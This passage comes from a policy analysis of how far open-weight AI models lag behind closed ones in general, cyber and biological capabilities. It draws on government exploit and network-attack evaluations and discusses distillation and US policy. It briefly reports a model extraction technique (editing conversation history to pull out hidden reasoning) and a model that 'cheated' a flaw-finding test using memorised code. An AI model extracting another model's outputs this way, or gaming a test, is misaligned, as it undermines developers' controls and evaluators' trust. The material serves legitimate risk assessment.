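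Dean Ball, who had recently joined OpenAI, found K3 about as good at agentic coding as the best public models of early 2026, which suggests a lag of 3.5 to 6.5 months. OpenAI competes with Moonshot, and Ball had used K3 only a little, but his impression is consistent with the index.

Later measurements did not settle the matter. Raschka puts K3's lag at release at 95 days, the time from OpenAI's release of GPT-5.5 to 27 July. SemiAnalysis reported in August that K3 scored higher than Fable 5 on its composite of agentic tests, which would support the claim that the lag is only weeks, since Fable 5 came out in June. Yet the firm's staff still preferred Fable 5 for daily work. They attributed this partly to Anthropic's better tools, and said that developers can easily train for public benchmarks. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found K3 significantly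 less capable at hacking than the newest closed models.

The claim that open models trail by only weeks therefore depends on user votes and on one set of four benchmarks whose compilers did not fully trust the result. The two broader indexes give lags of three months and five to six months. Most of the evidence fits a lag of three to six months, and the upper end is more likely for difficult work.

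### The estimates side by side

The table lists the estimates by date of publication. Lags are in months.

| Published | Source | Open model or period | Lag | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nov 2024 | TIME, on Epoch AI's study | Best open models of 2024 | About 12 | Benchmarks and training compute |
| Oct 2025 | Epoch AI | Average, Jan 2023 to Oct 2025 | 3.5 | Composite index; near-ties count as matches |
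| Dec 2025 | CAISI | Kimi K2 Thinking | Over 5.5 on agentic tasks | Inferred from its scores against Opus 4 |
| May 2026 | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 | Nine tests in five fields |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | Average, Jan to May 2026 | 4, or 6 by a stricter rule | Composite index |
| 2026 | 17-benchmark count | Best open models of 2026 | 4–6 public, 8–10 private | Threshold crossings |
| June 2026 | yaroslavvb | DeepSeek V4 Pro; GLM-5.2 | 2.2; 3.4 | Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index |
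| July 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.2 | About 6 | Nine tests in four fields |
| July 2026 | Axios | Kimi K3 | "Weeks" | User votes on Arena |
| July 2026 | Mowshowitz | Kimi K3 | At least 4, probably 6 | Judgement from benchmarks and early use |
| Aug 2026 | SemiAnalysis | DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025); Kimi K2.6; GLM-5.2 | 8.5; 4.8; 6 | A new composite for each period |
| Sept 2026 | Epoch AI | Best open models of 2026 | About 7 | Furniture assembly test |
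| Dec 2026 | Raschka | DeepSeek-R1; Kimi K3; Kimi K3.1 Pro; Amazon Ergo | 4.3; 3.1; 2.1; 5.7 at release | Artificial Analysis Progress Index |

Raschka puts the current lag on 3 December 2026 at 177 days for Ergo, the best American open model, and 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best Chinese one. The Chinese model was about three months ahead. People in most countries can download either, so a regulator who looked only at American open models would think closed models kept their lead almost twice as long as they did.

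### Whether the lag has narrowed

The best-supported change is that no closed leader since GPT-4 has kept its lead for as long. Open models took 14 to 16 months to match GPT-4, but only four to eight and a half months to match o1-preview. They took about eight months to match GPT-5, both on CAISI's tests and by the best estimates in Epoch AI's table. SemiAnalysis counts 4.8 months for Opus 4.5 and 6 months for GPT-5.2. A lighter designation lasting one year would have expired before any open model matched GPT-4, but it would have outlasted all of the later leads.

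According to SemiAnalysis, open models take half as long to catch up in each new period of AI development as in the one before. Three periods are little evidence for such a rule, and the latest fits it only if the lag is measured from Opus 4.5. GPT-5.2 scored higher on the firm's own tests, and open models took six months to match its score, well over half of the eight and a half months they took in the previous period.

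Estimates disagree on whether the lag grew or shrank during 2025. On yaroslavvb's index, it peaked at 9.8 months with DeepSeek V3 in December 2024, then fell to between 2 and 3.5 months. In the 17-benchmark count, it was smallest around the release of DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025 and has grown since on both public and private tests. The index's peak and the count's low point are therefore less than a month apart, and both involve DeepSeek models. Epoch AI's May 2026 table shows no steady trend. Its best estimates of the lag at release are 100 days for Alibaba's Qwen3 in July 2025, 229 days for DeepSeek-V3.2 in December 2025 and 153 days for Kimi K2.6 in April 2026.

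For 2026, the safest comparisons are between results from the same analyst. CAISI's figure fell from eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro to six for GLM-5.2. Raschka's fell from 95 days for Kimi K3 to 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Mowshowitz, writing between the two Kimi releases, thought the lag in months was the shortest yet. These all suggest that the lag narrowed somewhat during the year, but each series contains only two recent models. By SemiAnalysis's count, OpenAI and Anthropic together have released a new model every 51 days on average since late 2025. A small difference in an open model's score can therefore determine whether it matches one closed release or only the previous one, which changes its measured lag by about seven weeks, more than the 31-day drop in Raschka's figure.

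Differences between methods affect the estimates more than any of these changes. Estimates for V4 Pro differ by almost six months, and those for Kimi K3 range from weeks to eight months. Indexes built mostly from public tests, with generous rules for what counts as a match, tend to give lags of two to four months, while private tests, agentic tasks and stricter rules tend to give about five to ten. A regulator who switched from the first kind of measure to the second could double the apparent lag even if no model had changed.

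The credit should end when an open model becomes a real substitute for a closed one. The longer lag estimates are the better guide to when that will happen for difficult work, while the shorter ones are a reasonable warning that an open model may soon be good enough for easier tasks.

### What a month of lag is worth

Mowshowitz adds that a shorter lag does not necessarily mean that open models are closer to closed ones in ability, because progress has sped up and "the months are denser now".

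The release intervals that SemiAnalysis reports allow a rough check of this. In the reasoning period of 2024 and 2025, the leading closed laboratories released a model every 120 days on average, so a lag of eight and a half months covered about two releases. At one release every 51 days, a lag of 4.8 months covers almost three, and a lag of six months covers between three and four. Measured in closed releases, open models have fallen slightly further behind. But each release may bring a smaller improvement when releases are more frequent, so the count doesn't measure the lag in ability.

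Epoch AI's score gap is a more direct measure, and it grew from seven points to eight between the two studies. But Epoch AI revised the index between them, which changed the size of a point. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 were about six points apart in the October 2025 version and less than three apart in the May 2026 version. If the distance between those two models is a fair yardstick, the gap between open and closed models more than doubled. Some of the change may come from a correction to o3's score alone, but the figures are not evidence that open models were catching up with the frontier in ability during early 2026.

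## The lag in cyber and biological capabilities

A regulator who eases the rules on a closed model because of hacking risk needs to know when an open model can hack as well as the closed one. The lag in general ability is a poor estimate of the lag in hacking, because a model can be better or worse at hacking than expected from its overall score.

In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 was six months behind closed models in general ability but only four months behind in hacking, where it was about level with Claude Opus 4.6. A credit for closed release timed by the general lag would have lasted two months too long. Kimi K3 lagged more in hacking than in general ability. It was level with GPT-5.5 on Raschka's index, but on ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits (code that takes advantage of a software flaw), K3 scored 32% in one government evaluation and GPT-5.5 scored 41% in another. For K3, a credit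 timed by the general lag would have ended too early.

Open models trail closed ones more in some hacking skills than in others. Z.AI announced GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, in August 2026. By Z.AI's own figures, reported in eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, the new model scored 84.5% at finding software flaws, slightly above the 83.8% scored by Anthropic's closed Mythos 5. On ExploitBench it scored 54.4%, against 78.0% for Mythos 5. In a six-hour test of developing attacks, it completed 130 tasks and Mythos 5 completed 247. GLM-5.3 therefore had no visible lag in finding flaws but a clear one in exploiting them, so a regulator has to decide which of those skills the credit is for.

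### AISI's comparison of open and closed models

AISI's July 2026 study is the most careful published measurement of the cyber lag. It compared two open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, with older closed ones on short tasks and simulated networks.

The 70 short tasks cover skills such as finding flaws, exploiting them, attacking websites and breaking cryptography. AISI graded them by the experience a person would need. Eighteen suit someone with a technical background but little knowledge of security, 25 suit an apprentice with one to three years in the field, 19 need three to ten years of experience, and eight need an expert with ten years or more. Each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) per attempt.

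GLM-5.2 kept up with Opus 4.6 at all four levels of difficulty, and with GPT-5.3-Codex; both closed models were four months old. V4 Pro did about as well as Opus 4.5, which was five months older. The results are least certain at the expert level, the hardest, because it has only eight tasks and each is worth 12.5 percentage points. But the open models still matched the same closed models when AISI raised the token limit to 50 million and used its full set of 96 tasks.

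AISI's simulated networks test whether a model can plan and carry out a long attack without help. The main one, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines and a 32-step attack chain, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11, then stalled. Overall, it got about as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older.

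V4 Pro did worse. It got less far than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not among the best closed models at hacking even when it was new. By the definition of capability lag used here, V4 Pro was therefore more than seven months behind on this network, which is outside AISI's headline range of 4 to 7 months.

AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has far fewer networks than short tasks. It also can't tell from the results why a model stalled. GLM-5.2 may have lacked the hacking skill for the next step, or it may have lost track of a long plan. The cause affects how long the lag will last, because open models could overcome a planning problem by getting better at working for long periods, without special training in hacking.

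In internal tests, AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. The newer figure of 4 to 7 months suggests that open models were catching up faster, though it comes from only two models.

The open models were also much cheaper to run. At the developers' advertised prices, a full run on the network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro. On short tasks that both models in a pair solved every time, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task compared with $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 compared with $0.28 for V4 Pro. AISI ran the open models through other hosting companies, so the actual costs may have differed.

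For the price of one network run with Opus 4.6, someone could run V4 Pro about 71 times. The extra attempts matter for attacks that V4 Pro completes only occasionally, though they are little use for attacks it can't do at all. An attacker on a small budget might therefore switch to an open model before it matches the closed one in a test that gives both the same number of attempts.

AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open models because it made no special effort to get the best out of them. Attackers might make that effort, so the real lag could be somewhat shorter than measured. The simulated networks also had no defenders, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off alarms, so every model looks more dangerous than it would be against a well-guarded company. Nobody knows whether defences would hold back open models more than closed ones.

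### Kimi K3 on the same network

AISI tested Kimi K3 next, as it had said it would, this time jointly with CAISI. The two institutes published preliminary results on 23 July 2026, a few days before Moonshot was due to release the weights.

UK AISI and CAISI found that K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average in The Last Ones, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. TechInformed points out that the later steps need longer sequences of actions and more specialist knowledge, so the step count understates how far K3 was from the end.

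However, K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten runs. Four publicly released closed models had already done so, the best two in six and seven runs out of ten. GPT-5.5 completed it in two runs out of ten when AISI tested it in the spring, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. If one completed run is enough, K3 matched GPT-5.5 about three months after GPT-5.5's release, but no open model had yet completed the attack in most of its runs.

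Which standard is right depends on what a failed attempt costs the attacker. If each run succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in $n$ runs is

$$1 - (1 - p)^n.$$

An attacker whose model succeeds 70% of the time needs two runs for a 90% chance of at least one success, while an attacker whose model succeeds 10% of the time needs 22. The extra runs cost only money on a simulated network, but on a real one, 20 failed attacks would give the defenders many chances to notice. The 10% figure is also very uncertain, since one success in ten runs is compatible with a true rate anywhere from below 1% to about 45%.

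K3 had no such occasional successes on the hardest part of ExploitBench. The test consists of 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs web pages' code in Google's Chrome browser, and models earn credit for each stage of an exploit that works. The most serious stage is arbitrary code execution, where the attacker can make the target run any code they like. K3 did not reach this stage for any of the flaws, while the most capable closed models reached it for 20 on average.

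The institutes rightly called these results preliminary. The way Moonshot was hosting K3 limited them to a few tests, and they estimated its overall cyber ability from ExploitBench alone. They also switched off the outer layer of safeguards on the closed models to measure the models' maximum capability. That is the right comparison for estimating a capability lag, but it overstates what ordinary customers could do with the closed models, because the public versions keep those safeguards on. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks.

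### Why a sudden jump makes past lags a weak guide

By the time of these tests, the closed frontier had advanced considerably. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but withheld it from commercial release (Chmura, 2026, *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*). OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to its customers 16 days later. AISI said the two models made some of the largest jumps in cyber capability since it began testing in 2023. On expert-level tasks in its advanced set, Mythos Preview scored 68.6% and GPT-5.5 71.4%, compared with 52.4% for GPT-5.4, which is seven weeks older than GPT-5.5.

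The four-month lag that AISI measured for GLM-5.2 does not cover this jump, because analysts can calculate a lag only for a level that an open model has already reached. GLM-5.2 had reached the level that closed models had reached in February. AISI warned that its result does not predict whether open models will repeat the advances of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

Suppose that closed models gain one point of capability a month and open models follow five months behind. In month 12, closed models jump from 12 points to 18. Open models reach 12 points in month 17, so an analyst measuring then still reports a lag of five months. The later lag depends on whether open developers can copy whatever caused the jump. If they can, they reach 18 points soon afterwards and the lag stays near five months. If they cannot, and continue to gain one point a month, they reach 18 points in month 23 and the lag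 grows to 11 months. Until month 17, the measured lag is the same in both cases.

A regulator who used past lags to set the length of a credit in May 2026 could not have known whether that length was about right or whether the credit would run out while Mythos Preview was still far ahead of any open model. Finding out would have required tests of later open models.

### GLM-5.3 and the models of April

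Those tests came within a few months. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported on 14 August that Z.AI would hold back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws. Selected security partners evaluated the model during that time, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Z.AI then published the weights under a permissive licence.

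Japan's AI Safety Institute, a government body separate from the British one, compared GLM-5.2 with Claude models on ExploitBench and reported on 2 October that advanced exploit-writing had spread to open models only to a limited extent. GLM-5.3 had been available for about a month by then. The institute then ran the same test on GLM-5.3 and got a very different result. It published this on 30 October, and the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 described it in *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). GLM-5.3 scored 52%, compared with 21% for GLM-5.2 and 33% for the closed Claude Opus 4.8. It achieved arbitrary code execution for seven of the 41 flaws, while Kimi K3, whose weights came out about a month earlier, had achieved it for none.

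Several organisations have run ExploitBench, so it is the best record of how open models responded to the jump in April.

| Model | Weights | Released in 2026 | Score | Tester |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Closed | 7 April, to selected users | 57% | CAISI |
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | 23 April | 41% | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2 | Open | 16 June | 21% | CAISI |
| Kimi K3 | Open | 27 July | 32% | UK AISI and CAISI |
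| GLM-5.3 | Open | Late August | 52% | Japan's AI Safety Institute |
| GLM-5.3 | Open | Late August | 61% | CAISI, best of three attempts |

GLM-5.3 passed GPT-5.5 about four months after GPT-5.5's release and came close to Mythos Preview less than five months after Anthropic announced it. The testers used somewhat different set-ups, so differences of a few points mean little. The Japanese institute gave each model one attempt per flaw, and its score for Opus 4.8 was five points lower than CAISI's, which suggests that its 52% for GLM-5.3 is not an overestimate. On this test, the jump did not lengthen the lag, because open models repeated it in about the time that AISI had measured for smaller advances.

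Anthropic reached a similar conclusion in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), writing that it had expected abilities like those of Mythos Preview to spread and that models with them "have now arrived". Anthropic competes with Z.AI, but the government tests support its conclusion for exploit-writing. The article reports that CAISI's 17 September assessment also found GLM-5.3 to be the most cyber-capable open model.

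GLM-5.3 was better than Kimi K3 at writing exploits, even though it has only 320 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights) and Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion. The smaller model also needs much less hardware, so more people can run it privately.

Models may score well on known flaws partly because they remember the answers. The flaws in ExploitBench, their fixes and sometimes working exploits were public before the test, and the Japanese institute said it could not tell whether GLM-5.3 had worked out its solutions or learned them in training. The security company Irregular found direct evidence of memorised code in a different test, where GLM-5.3 had to find flaws planted in open-source software. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that code the model reconstructed from memory contributed to about 80% of the successful runs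 Irregular examined. Irregular had seen closed models do this too, so memorisation probably raises the scores of both open and closed models, and its effect on the lag is unknown.

In a controlled experiment published on 29 October, Epoch AI tested GLM-5.3 on something closer to a real attack. Starting from security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users, the model built working exploits for six releases of the Firefox browser, at about $1,000 each. Memory is a less likely explanation here, because a fix that users are still waiting for would usually be newer than a model's training data. The result also goes beyond ExploitBench, which tests V8 without the other protections of a complete browser. Firefox has over 200 million users, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. However, GLM-5.3 did not have to discover the flaws, and the danger from this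 use ends for each user when the update arrives.

GLM-5.3 had less success with long attacks. Irregular tested it on 13 scenarios based on real incidents that require a model to choose a route, carry out interdependent steps and recover from failures. It completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model, but AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) noted that GLM-5.3 still trailed the leading models.

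Irregular had seen closed models begin the same kind of progress with GPT-5.2 in December 2025. If GLM-5.3 is now where GPT-5.2 was then, the lag on these scenarios is about eight months. This is only a rough guess, because Irregular did not say that the two models were equal, but it agrees with AISI's finding that open models are further behind on long attacks than on short tasks. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* likewise found that GLM-5.2 did best on self-contained technical tasks and less well on multi-stage attacks and open-ended research.

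The Japanese tests also show the risk of relying on a single evaluation. In the institute's first attempt, GLM-5.3 scored only 4%, well below its predecessor. The records showed that the model had submitted nothing for scoring in 32 of the 41 tasks. After staff corrected three settings in the software that connected the model to the test, its score rose to 52%. GLM-5.2 gained less than four points from the same changes. A regulator who had accepted the first result would have concluded that the most capable open model in the world posed hardly any risk. Any weak result for an open model may understate its capabilities, because users can adjust the tools and settings until they find what works.

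### Epoch AI's cyber index

Epoch AI's main index combines tests of general ability, and it also has a separate index for cybersecurity tests. On 16 October 2026 it reported that GLM-5.3 was the best open model on the cybersecurity index. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, placed the model where the closed frontier had been 6 to 7 months earlier. Epoch AI put the early-2026 lag in general ability at four months.

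The size of the lag depends on whether it is counted back from the publication of the index result or from the release of the weights. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in another issue of *The Epoch Brief*, wrote that the best open model scores about the same as the top closed models "from 6-7 months ago". Taken literally, that means 6-7 months before October, which puts GLM-5.3 level with the top closed models of mid-March to mid-April. Since the weights came out in late August, the lag at release would have been about four and a half to five and a half months, which is close to the result on ExploitBench.

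If Epoch AI instead counted back from the release of the weights, GLM-5.3 was level with the closed models of late January to late February, before the April jump. GLM-5.3 would then be hardly better overall than GLM-5.2, which AISI and CAISI had already judged level with Opus 4.6 from February. Given how much GLM-5.3 improved on ExploitBench, the first interpretation seems more likely.

The cyber estimates are fairly consistent. In 2026, open models reached a given level on short tasks and exploit-writing about four to five and a half months after closed models. For long attacks, the lag was closer to seven or eight months, but there is much less evidence for that estimate. A regulator who fears that amateurs will get ready-made exploits should therefore plan for a shorter lag than one who fears autonomous attacks on whole networks.

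The estimates cover only the capabilities that open models had matched by the autumn. According to Z.AI's own figures, Mythos 5 was already about 24 points ahead of GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench when GLM-5.3 was released. How long that lead will last is as uncertain as it was for Mythos Preview's lead in April.

### Biology

Nobody has published a comparable estimate of how many months open models trail closed ones in biological capabilities. The closest thing to a direct comparison dates from August 2025, when OpenAI tested its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b before releasing it. The questions covered troubleshooting and tacit knowledge, the know-how that laboratory workers tend to pick up by experience. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below o3, OpenAI's leading closed model. Two open models that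 were already available, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek's R1 update of May 2025, did about as well.

OpenAI released o3 on 16 April 2025, six weeks before the R1 update. If a near-tie counts as a match, the lag on this test was at least six weeks. It was longer if an older closed model had already reached the same score.

The near-tie may also reflect the limits of the test. The best models, open and closed, all scored within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts, so the test may no longer distinguish between them, as has happened with the mathematics tests in CAISI's general assessments. Answering questions about laboratory problems is also different from helping someone solve them in the lab. OpenAI concluded that releasing gpt-oss could add new biological risk, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that existing open models had already made the release irrelevant.

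CAISI's more recent test of GLM-5.2 measured how readily the model answered a private set of sensitive biological questions. GLM-5.2 answered more often and in more detail than the American models, though less often than other Chinese models. CAISI states that the test does not assess accuracy, so a detailed wrong answer counts as much as a detailed right one. In an open model, accuracy matters more than readiness to answer, since users can remove the model's tendency to refuse.

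General science tests give a little indirect evidence. On FrontierScience, which covers physics, chemistry and biology, GLM-5.2 scored 74.5% in CAISI's tests, compared with 79.0% for GPT-5.5 and 83.0% for Mythos Preview. The gap in scientific knowledge was much smaller than the gap in exploit-writing, where Mythos Preview scored more than twice as high as GLM-5.2. But most of the knowledge in these tests has nothing to do with weapons, and misusing biology would also take practical skills that the tests do not cover.

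Biological capability is harder to measure than hacking capability. A tester can run an exploit on an isolated computer and see at once whether it works. To find out whether a model helps with laboratory work, researchers need experts to judge its answers, or trials comparing people who have the model's help with people who do not. Such trials are slow, and a developer may release a successor to an open model before its trial ends.

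The level that an open model would have to match is also often unknown. In February 2026, even after extensive tests, Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Opus 4.6 could help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. If a developer cannot establish what its own closed model can do, it is hard to say when an open model has matched it.

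## Why open models catch up and what could change the lag

A regulator who sets an end date for a closed-release credit is predicting how long open developers will take to match a model that may have just come out. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 calls this the forward-looking gap. Nearly all published estimates measure past gaps, so they are a guide to future ones only if the conditions that let open developers catch up continue.

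### Compute and copied methods

Open developers have far less computing power than the leading closed developers. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as two Chinese open-weight developers, MiniMax and Z.AI, combined. AI labs use most of their compute for experiments, so having less of it limits how many ideas a lab can test as well as how much training it can do.

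But the compute needed to reach a given capability falls as researchers find better methods and data. Epoch AI estimates that training DeepSeek's R1 took 4 × 10^24 operations, about a tenth of Epoch's speculative figure for OpenAI's o1. Moonshot says that Kimi K3's design and training made it about 2.5 times as efficient as K2 at turning compute into capability. Running a model of a given capability also takes less hardware over time. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched frontier models within a year.

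Some of this saving comes from copying. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's protein-structure model, within seven months of its release, and several labs built reasoning models within months of o1. SemiAnalysis describes a repeating cycle in which one closed lab makes an advance and the others work out how it did so. Epoch AI doubts that copying alone could make up for a tenfold shortage of compute. A lab that knew the full training method on release day would still need perhaps three months for a training run, and closed labs can also read open developers' papers.

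A simple model gives a sense of scale. Suppose that closed leaders have $k$ times as much compute as open developers, that the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of $g$ each year, and that everyone's compute grows by a factor of $h$ each year. The lag in years is then

$$L = \frac{\ln k}{\ln (g h)}.$$

A tenfold compute gap implies a lag of about 12.6 months if both yearly factors are three. Most estimates for 2026 are shorter, between three and eight months. The assumed rates may be too slow, but distillation could also explain the difference.

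### How closed release can shorten its own window

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. A developer sends the stronger model many prompts, then trains its own model to produce similar answers. The developer can also use the stronger model to grade the weaker model's attempts.

DeepSeek showed how well this can work when it trained smaller Qwen models on R1's outputs. These models came much closer to R1 in mathematics than in scientific knowledge. The 32-billion-parameter version scored 94.3% on the MATH test, against 97.3% for R1, and 62.1% on GPQA-Diamond, a science test, against 71.5%. The smallest version, with 1.5 billion parameters, still scored 83.9% on MATH but only 33.8% on GPQA-Diamond.

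Closed developers keep their weights private but sell access to their models' answers, which others can use to train competing models, a practice called distillation. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who worked on the open model Olmo 3, estimated in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that these exchanges came to between 150 and 400 billion tokens. One of Olmo 3's training datasets had 20 billion. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* that in September Anthropic linked more than 23 million exchanges to Moonshot alone.

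A closed developer that sells access to its model may be helping to train the open model that catches up with its own. Epoch AI's weak guess is that distillation narrows a tenfold compute gap "several times" without closing it. If distillation narrows the gap fourfold, the effective gap in the formula falls from 10 to 2.5 and the lag from 12.6 months to 5. On those assumptions, selling access would shorten a closed developer's lead by more than seven months.

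The controls that justify a credit for closed release, such as checking customers and banning accounts, are also a developer's main defence against distillation. Attackers can extract a model's reasoning by editing earlier parts of a conversation while keeping the hidden record of the model's thinking. In 2026, Anthropic began blocking such edits for new API accounts on several models, and for all API accounts on its newest two. It also built a system to detect bulk extraction and began charging for some malicious requests that return nothing useful. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports Anthropic's claim that these measures cut extractable reasoning by 90 to 99 percent.

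No developer can protect its window alone, though, if competitors sell access to models that are nearly as good. Anthropic warned that distillers would move to less protected services. Within weeks, Moonshot had begun distilling Google's and Meta's models because OpenAI's and Anthropic's had become harder to copy, according to Reuters reporting cited by Constantin.

### How much of the catching up is distillation

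A joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee and the House's select committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2026) concluded that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. Lambert thinks distillation, which trains a student model on another model's answers, helps but is not crucial, and doubts that anyone could easily convert its effect into months of lag. Training on some answers makes the student model worse, so using them well is a research problem. The best models also need large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts, and developers have to pay for the computing needed to run those attempts.

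DeepSeek's success casts doubt on the idea that distillation explains most of open models' progress. Its models are among China's strongest, yet Anthropic attributed only 150,000 exchanges to it, compared with 3.4 million for Moonshot and 13 million for MiniMax. *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) argues from this comparison that nobody yet knows how much distillation contributes, and suggests that CAISI find out. The count covers only the distillation Anthropic detected on its own service, so DeepSeek may have distilled other models more heavily.

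Kimi K3 was strong at general work but weak at hacking. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that Moonshot trained it largely on Claude's answers, from which Anthropic's safety filters had removed advanced hacking. If this explains K3's weakness, it would be good news for closed release, because a developer could sell ordinary use of a model without passing on its most dangerous skills. But K3 may instead have been weak at hacking because Moonshot gave it little practice.

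Blocking closed models' answers about hacking did not keep the ability out of open models for long. Z.AI's model card, *GLM-5.3* (2026), attributes all of the model's gains over GLM-5.2 to post-training (the later stages of training) on the same base model. Z.AI had the model practise cyber tasks in controlled environments, and its score on ExploitBench more than doubled. A computer can check whether an exploit works, so a developer can train this skill without a closed model's answers. Z.AI may still have distilled other helpful skills from closed models.

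The most direct evidence comes from the months after closed developers tightened access. Z.AI had planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November 2026. People familiar with the matter told Reuters that the model was late partly because of better safeguards against distillation, and that Z.AI had hoped to finish it by the end of the year (The Business Times, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, 2026). That suggests a delay of a month or two, only partly due to the safeguards. GLM-5.5 is also about four times the size of GLM-5.3, which could have contributed to the delay.

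Distillation therefore probably shortens the lag, but the evidence doesn't support attributing most of the catching up to it. In *On Kimi K3*, Mowshowitz similarly calls distillation clearly part of the explanation for K3, but nothing close to all of it.

### Whether the best open developers keep publishing

A strong Chinese model shortens the lag only if its developer publishes the weights. Dean Ball, whom Mowshowitz quotes, thinks Chinese companies do so partly from conviction and partly because few customers would pay for a closed model that is behind the frontier. He adds that China lacks the chips to serve many customers itself. If he is right, companies that catch up could have less reason to publish their weights, because more customers would pay for their closed models. Alibaba has already tried closed releases, but according to Mowshowitz it went back to open ones because its models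 were not good enough to compete with other closed models.

American companies have changed their minds about open release too. Mark Zuckerberg argued for open models in July 2024, but by April 2026 Meta planned to keep its next generation of models closed at first and offer open versions "eventually".

Safety concerns can also delay publication. Z.AI held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks in August 2026. According to Axios, the company used the time to test and strengthen its controls, but acknowledged that it would have no say in how people modified or used the model afterwards. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that three days after the announcement, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open models with such cybersecurity skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". Z.AI presented the release as helpful to defenders and offered to scan open-source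 projects for bugs.

The two-week delay adds little to a lag of several months. It matters more as a precedent, because a developer that holds back one model for two weeks might hold back a more dangerous one for longer, or for good. Z.AI did release this model, in both a full version, GLM-5.3 (753 billion parameters), and a smaller one, GLM-5.3 Flash (320 billion). The full model's page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, lists about 410,000 downloads in a month and 37 compressed versions.

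The Chinese government could stop its companies from publishing open models. The House Homeland Security Committee cites reports that Beijing has considered restricting overseas access to China's most advanced models. If Chinese companies stopped publishing, the models already released would stay in circulation, but the next leading open model would have to come from another country. In early December the best American open model was about three months behind the best Chinese one.

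More American developers are now publishing weights, which would limit the damage to open models if Chinese developers stopped. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) noted in September that a major American laboratory had returned to open weights. The start-up Reflection AI released its first open model, Beam, in October. Nvidia, which has invested about $800 million in Reflection, has a commercial reason to keep supporting open models because their users need chips. But the House committees found in November that the United States had no open model that could compete with the Chinese ones on both price and performance.

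### The debate in Washington

American officials have considered restricting Chinese open models several times. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported that in 2025 they discussed putting Chinese laboratories on the Entity List, a trade blacklist, and making American companies that hosted Chinese models liable for security breaches. Colleagues who feared that regulation would stifle innovation stopped those plans.

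Kimi K3 revived the idea in July 2026. The White House distinguished ordinary distillation, which it called vital to open innovation, from covert, industrial-scale distillation, which it treated as theft. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions and the Entity List would be "on the table" for the second kind, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026).

The dispute also had a commercial side. The New York Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had pressed for restrictions on Chinese rivals on national security grounds, while executives at Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Meta worried that the two companies would lock in their market position. Yet OpenAI signed an open letter against "premature restrictions" on open models, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote that his company had never advocated a ban, as CFR's *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* records.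 Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026) proposed testing every model for dangerous capabilities and basing access to the American market on the results.

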